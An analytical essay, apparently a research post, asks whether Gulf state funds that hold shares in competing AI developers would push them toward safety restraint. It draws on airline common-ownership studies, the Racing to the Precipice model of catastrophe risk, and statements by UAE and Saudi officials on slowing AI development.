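Regulators often measure concentration by squaring each company's percentage of the market and adding the results, so two airlines that split a route equally score 5,000. Azar, Schmalz and Tecu (2014), in *Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership*, adjusted this measure to account for shareholders that competing airlines have in common. The adjustment raised measured concentration by ten times the increase that US authorities presume likely to strengthen market power. Ticket prices on a route also tended to be higher when common ownership there increased. This relationship held when they used only the ownership changes that resulted from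 the combination of two large asset managers, which probably had little to do with conditions on any particular route.

In *"Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership" at Seven Years* (2021), Tecu called the original paper potentially the first empirical evidence that common ownership was reducing competition. The paper also drew strong criticism, including from Dennis, Gerardi and Schenone, who argued that its result came from the airlines' market shares, which are part of the measure it used, and not from who owned the airlines. Azar, Schmalz and Tecu replied that their critics' test had failed to separate market shares from ownership. They wrote that changes in ownership still predicted changes in price in a test that did separate them, and that their original estimates had been too low. The dispute is technical, and outsiders should probably treat the effect as plausible but unsettled.

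A later airline study is harder to reconcile with the hope that Gulf funds will favour restraint. *Revisiting the Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership* distinguishes between owning several companies in one industry and owning companies across many industries. Prices were higher where more airlines had the same owners, but lower where those owners also held companies in other industries. Common ownership by BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, which own a little of nearly everything, was associated with lower prices. This makes sense if their other companies buy air travel and benefit from low fares.

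Abu Dhabi resembles that kind of owner. Besides shares in AI developers, it has data centres that need tenants and a state oil company that is adopting OpenAI's models, and it hopes AI will raise output across its economy. If AI became scarce or expensive, Abu Dhabi could lose more in these areas than it gained on its shares.

The airline results also concern prices, and an AI company can compete less on price without taking more care. OpenAI and Anthropic might charge customers more and spend the extra profit on training. An article in ProMarket describes a study in which common ownership also changed how companies innovate, including their choices about automating tasks. But that finding doesn't show that common ownership would lead a company to delay a dangerous model.

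The larger obstacle is the small size of the state's stakes. Research on common ownership usually assumes that managers weigh each shareholder's wishes by its votes, and that each shareholder cares about a company in proportion to its shares. Suppose A's founder owns 40 percent of A and none of B, the state owns 2 percent of each, and all other holdings are too small to matter. The founder adds 0.4 × 0.4, or 0.16, to the weight A's managers give A's value. The state adds 0.02 × 0.02, or 0.0004, to the weight they give each company's value. The weight on B's value relative to A's is therefore 0.0004 divided by 0.1604, or about 0.0025, which is less than a hundredth of the 0.4 needed for A to hold back. The state would have to own about a third of both companies to reach 0.4.

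Real Gulf shareholders are probably weaker than the shareholder in this calculation, since Musk has most of the votes at SpaceX and Anthropic's founders can outvote its other shareholders. Amazon has invested in both Anthropic and OpenAI and is a much bigger common owner than any Gulf fund is known to be, so it should be the first to favour restraint if owning rivals has that effect. However, its known terms with OpenAI reward that company for reaching AGI.

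Legal limits on a shareholder's influence also apply whether it pushes for faster releases or slower ones. An investor's right to advise on releases could trigger a CFIUS review even if the investor always advised waiting. A shareholder that arranged for two rivals to delay their models together might also breach competition law.

### Adding the risk of disaster

In the invented example, racing destroys value but never causes a catastrophe. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016) includes the possibility of catastrophe, and *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates and builds on that model. Each team has some level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds transformative AI first. The winner's safety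 level is the chance that the AI turns out well. If it turns out badly, every team gets nothing.

The original model also includes enmity, a measure of how much a team minds losing to another. It runs from 0, where the loser is as happy as the winner, to 1, where the loser gets nothing even if all goes well.

In one example, two teams know each other's capability, the leader is ahead by 0.3, and enmity is 1. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5, the other team could win by choosing just under 0.2. It would do so because an almost 20 percent chance of success is better than a certain loss. The leader can prevent this only by cutting its safety level to 0.3, where the other team can't overtake it even with no safety. The chance of disaster is then 70 percent.

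Common ownership reduces risk in this model by lowering enmity. If both managers give a rival's success a weight of 0.4, losing safely is worth 40 percent as much as winning safely, and enmity falls from 1 to 0.6. The leader can now choose a safety level of 0.5. The other team could still win by choosing a safety level just under 0.2, but it does slightly better by losing, which gives it a 50 percent chance of an outcome worth 0.4, for an expected value of 0.2. The risk of disaster falls from 70 percent to 50 percent. With a weight of 1, neither team would have any reason to cut safety.

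The model supports the argument that common owners make restraint easier, if managers listen to them. A state that cared which company won would make restraint harder. If Abu Dhabi wanted OpenAI to finish first because OpenAI is to operate Stargate UAE, its influence would increase enmity between the American companies.

The rivalry between the United States and China is harder to soften through shared ownership. In November 2026 Mubadala's chief executive, Khaldoon Al Mubarak, said that a country has to choose one or the other and that Abu Dhabi was "betting on the US technology stack" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Mubadala CEO*). A fund that has chosen one side has no financial reason to mind if the other loses. Saudi Arabia's investment in Zhipu gave it an interest in both sides, but probably one too small to matter.

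Armstrong and colleagues also found that the danger rises as teams learn more about each other's capabilities. A shareholder in several rivals could therefore increase the danger by passing on what it knew, perhaps while trying to reassure one company that another was not far ahead. OpenAI's threat to cut off confidential information from investors that take active stakes in its competitors would help prevent this.

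Other researchers disagree about how firmly competitors are locked into racing. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a contest in which the winner gains a large advantage and a catastrophe would hit everyone. In this model, competitors race no matter how bad the catastrophe would be. An owner with equal stakes in all of them would gain nothing from one beating another, so it would still have reason to avoid a catastrophe. But it would need control over every competitor to do much to prevent one.

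*Against racing to AGI* (2025) rejects the prisoner's dilemma as a description of the race, partly because racing makes opponents more likely to race too. In the invented example, A would do better by holding back if it thought B was at least 70 percent likely to copy whatever it did, even if A cared nothing for B and they had no shareholders in common. A company that could make its restraint visible and easy to copy might achieve more this way than a 2 percent shareholder could.

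### What Gulf officials have said about slowing AI

When Amodei called for slower AI development on 12 September 2026, Altman and Musk both agreed, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic boss calls for AI slowdown, Altman and Musk agree*. The Straits Times' *Anthropic boss calls for slowing pace of AI development* (2026) reported that Altman supported a voluntary slowdown.

Less than four weeks later the UAE government took the opposite position. Omar Al Olama, the minister of state for AI, told CNBC that his country would not slow AI down or ask companies to stop advancing. Al Bayan reported that he described the UAE's attitude as "cautious optimism" and thought the global debate had become dangerously pessimistic. Asked about recent leaks and break-ins involving AI laboratories, he replied that people greatly exaggerate what the systems can do. He accepted that AI carries risks but ruled out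 the bleakest scenarios, and that view leaves little reason to limit superintelligence.

Al Olama did want AI companies to be accountable for what they do. He objected to them calling themselves "labs" because he thought the word made profit-seeking businesses sound like public-spirited institutions with no liabilities. He said the UAE already regulates AI before problems arise, with rules designed not to obstruct innovation.

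This is the clearest Gulf statement on the subject, and it fits the view that state investors bring national aims. But it doesn't show that those aims influenced any company. Al Olama is a federal minister, MGX belongs to Abu Dhabi, and the newspaper's account does not mention the fund. He may also think Amodei exaggerates the danger, in which case he would oppose a slowdown whatever his country owned. His position also predates MGX's 2026 purchases. In April 2025 he described the UAE's approach as acceleration, according to Economy Middle East's *Dubai AI Week*.

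The UAE's AI minister has supported other kinds of limits. Six days after the CNBC interview appeared in Al Bayan, Christou (2026) reported in *'Minimise catastrophes': UAE's AI minister highlights dangers of autonomous arms* that he had called on the major powers to agree on rules for AI in destructive systems. Such rules would restrict how armies use AI but might not affect the pace of development.

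At the United Nations in July, Al Olama wanted access to technology and infrastructure to take priority, Combs (2026) reported in *Tyrannical AI can be avoided, UAE minister tells UN*. *UAE AI Minister Pushes for Guardrails to Keep AI From Becoming 'Tyrannical'*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, reported that he also called for stronger global governance and warned against concentrated technological power. He spoke six days after Washington lifted its restrictions on the two Anthropic models. A country that depends on foreign developers has good reason to fear being shut out, and it might object more to a company that withheld a model from some countries than to one that released it to everyone six months late.

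Saudi officials have talked mostly about their ambitions. Humain's chief executive, Tareq Amin, says the kingdom plans to become a global leader in AI, according to *The 'Switzerland' of AI* (Martin, 2026). At the same UN meeting, Qatar launched an international alliance for AI ethics, which could be compatible with either fast or slow AI development. It is unclear whether either government has taken a position on slowing AI or limiting superintelligence.

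It is also unclear whether MGX, QIA or PIF has answered the 2026 calls for a slowdown. On 16 November, an interviewer asked Al Mubarak, who is also MGX's vice chairman, whether an AI "winter" was coming. He said it was, meaning a turn in the economic cycle, and that it could be a pleasant one. Stanciuc reported that he considered a shortage of computing power the industry's biggest problem. He gave no sign of supporting a delay for safety, though someone who wants more computing power could still support one.

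MGX bought more Anthropic shares three days after that interview, though Amodei had been calling for slower development since September. His views evidently didn't deter the fund, which may have agreed with him, expected his calls to have little effect, or cared only about the price.

If MGX reasoned like the owner in the invented example, it would have reason to support the waiting period that Amodei wants the law to impose on every frontier company. The rule would apply to all three American developers in which MGX has shares, and to Google. But supporting it in public would mean contradicting the UAE's own AI minister.
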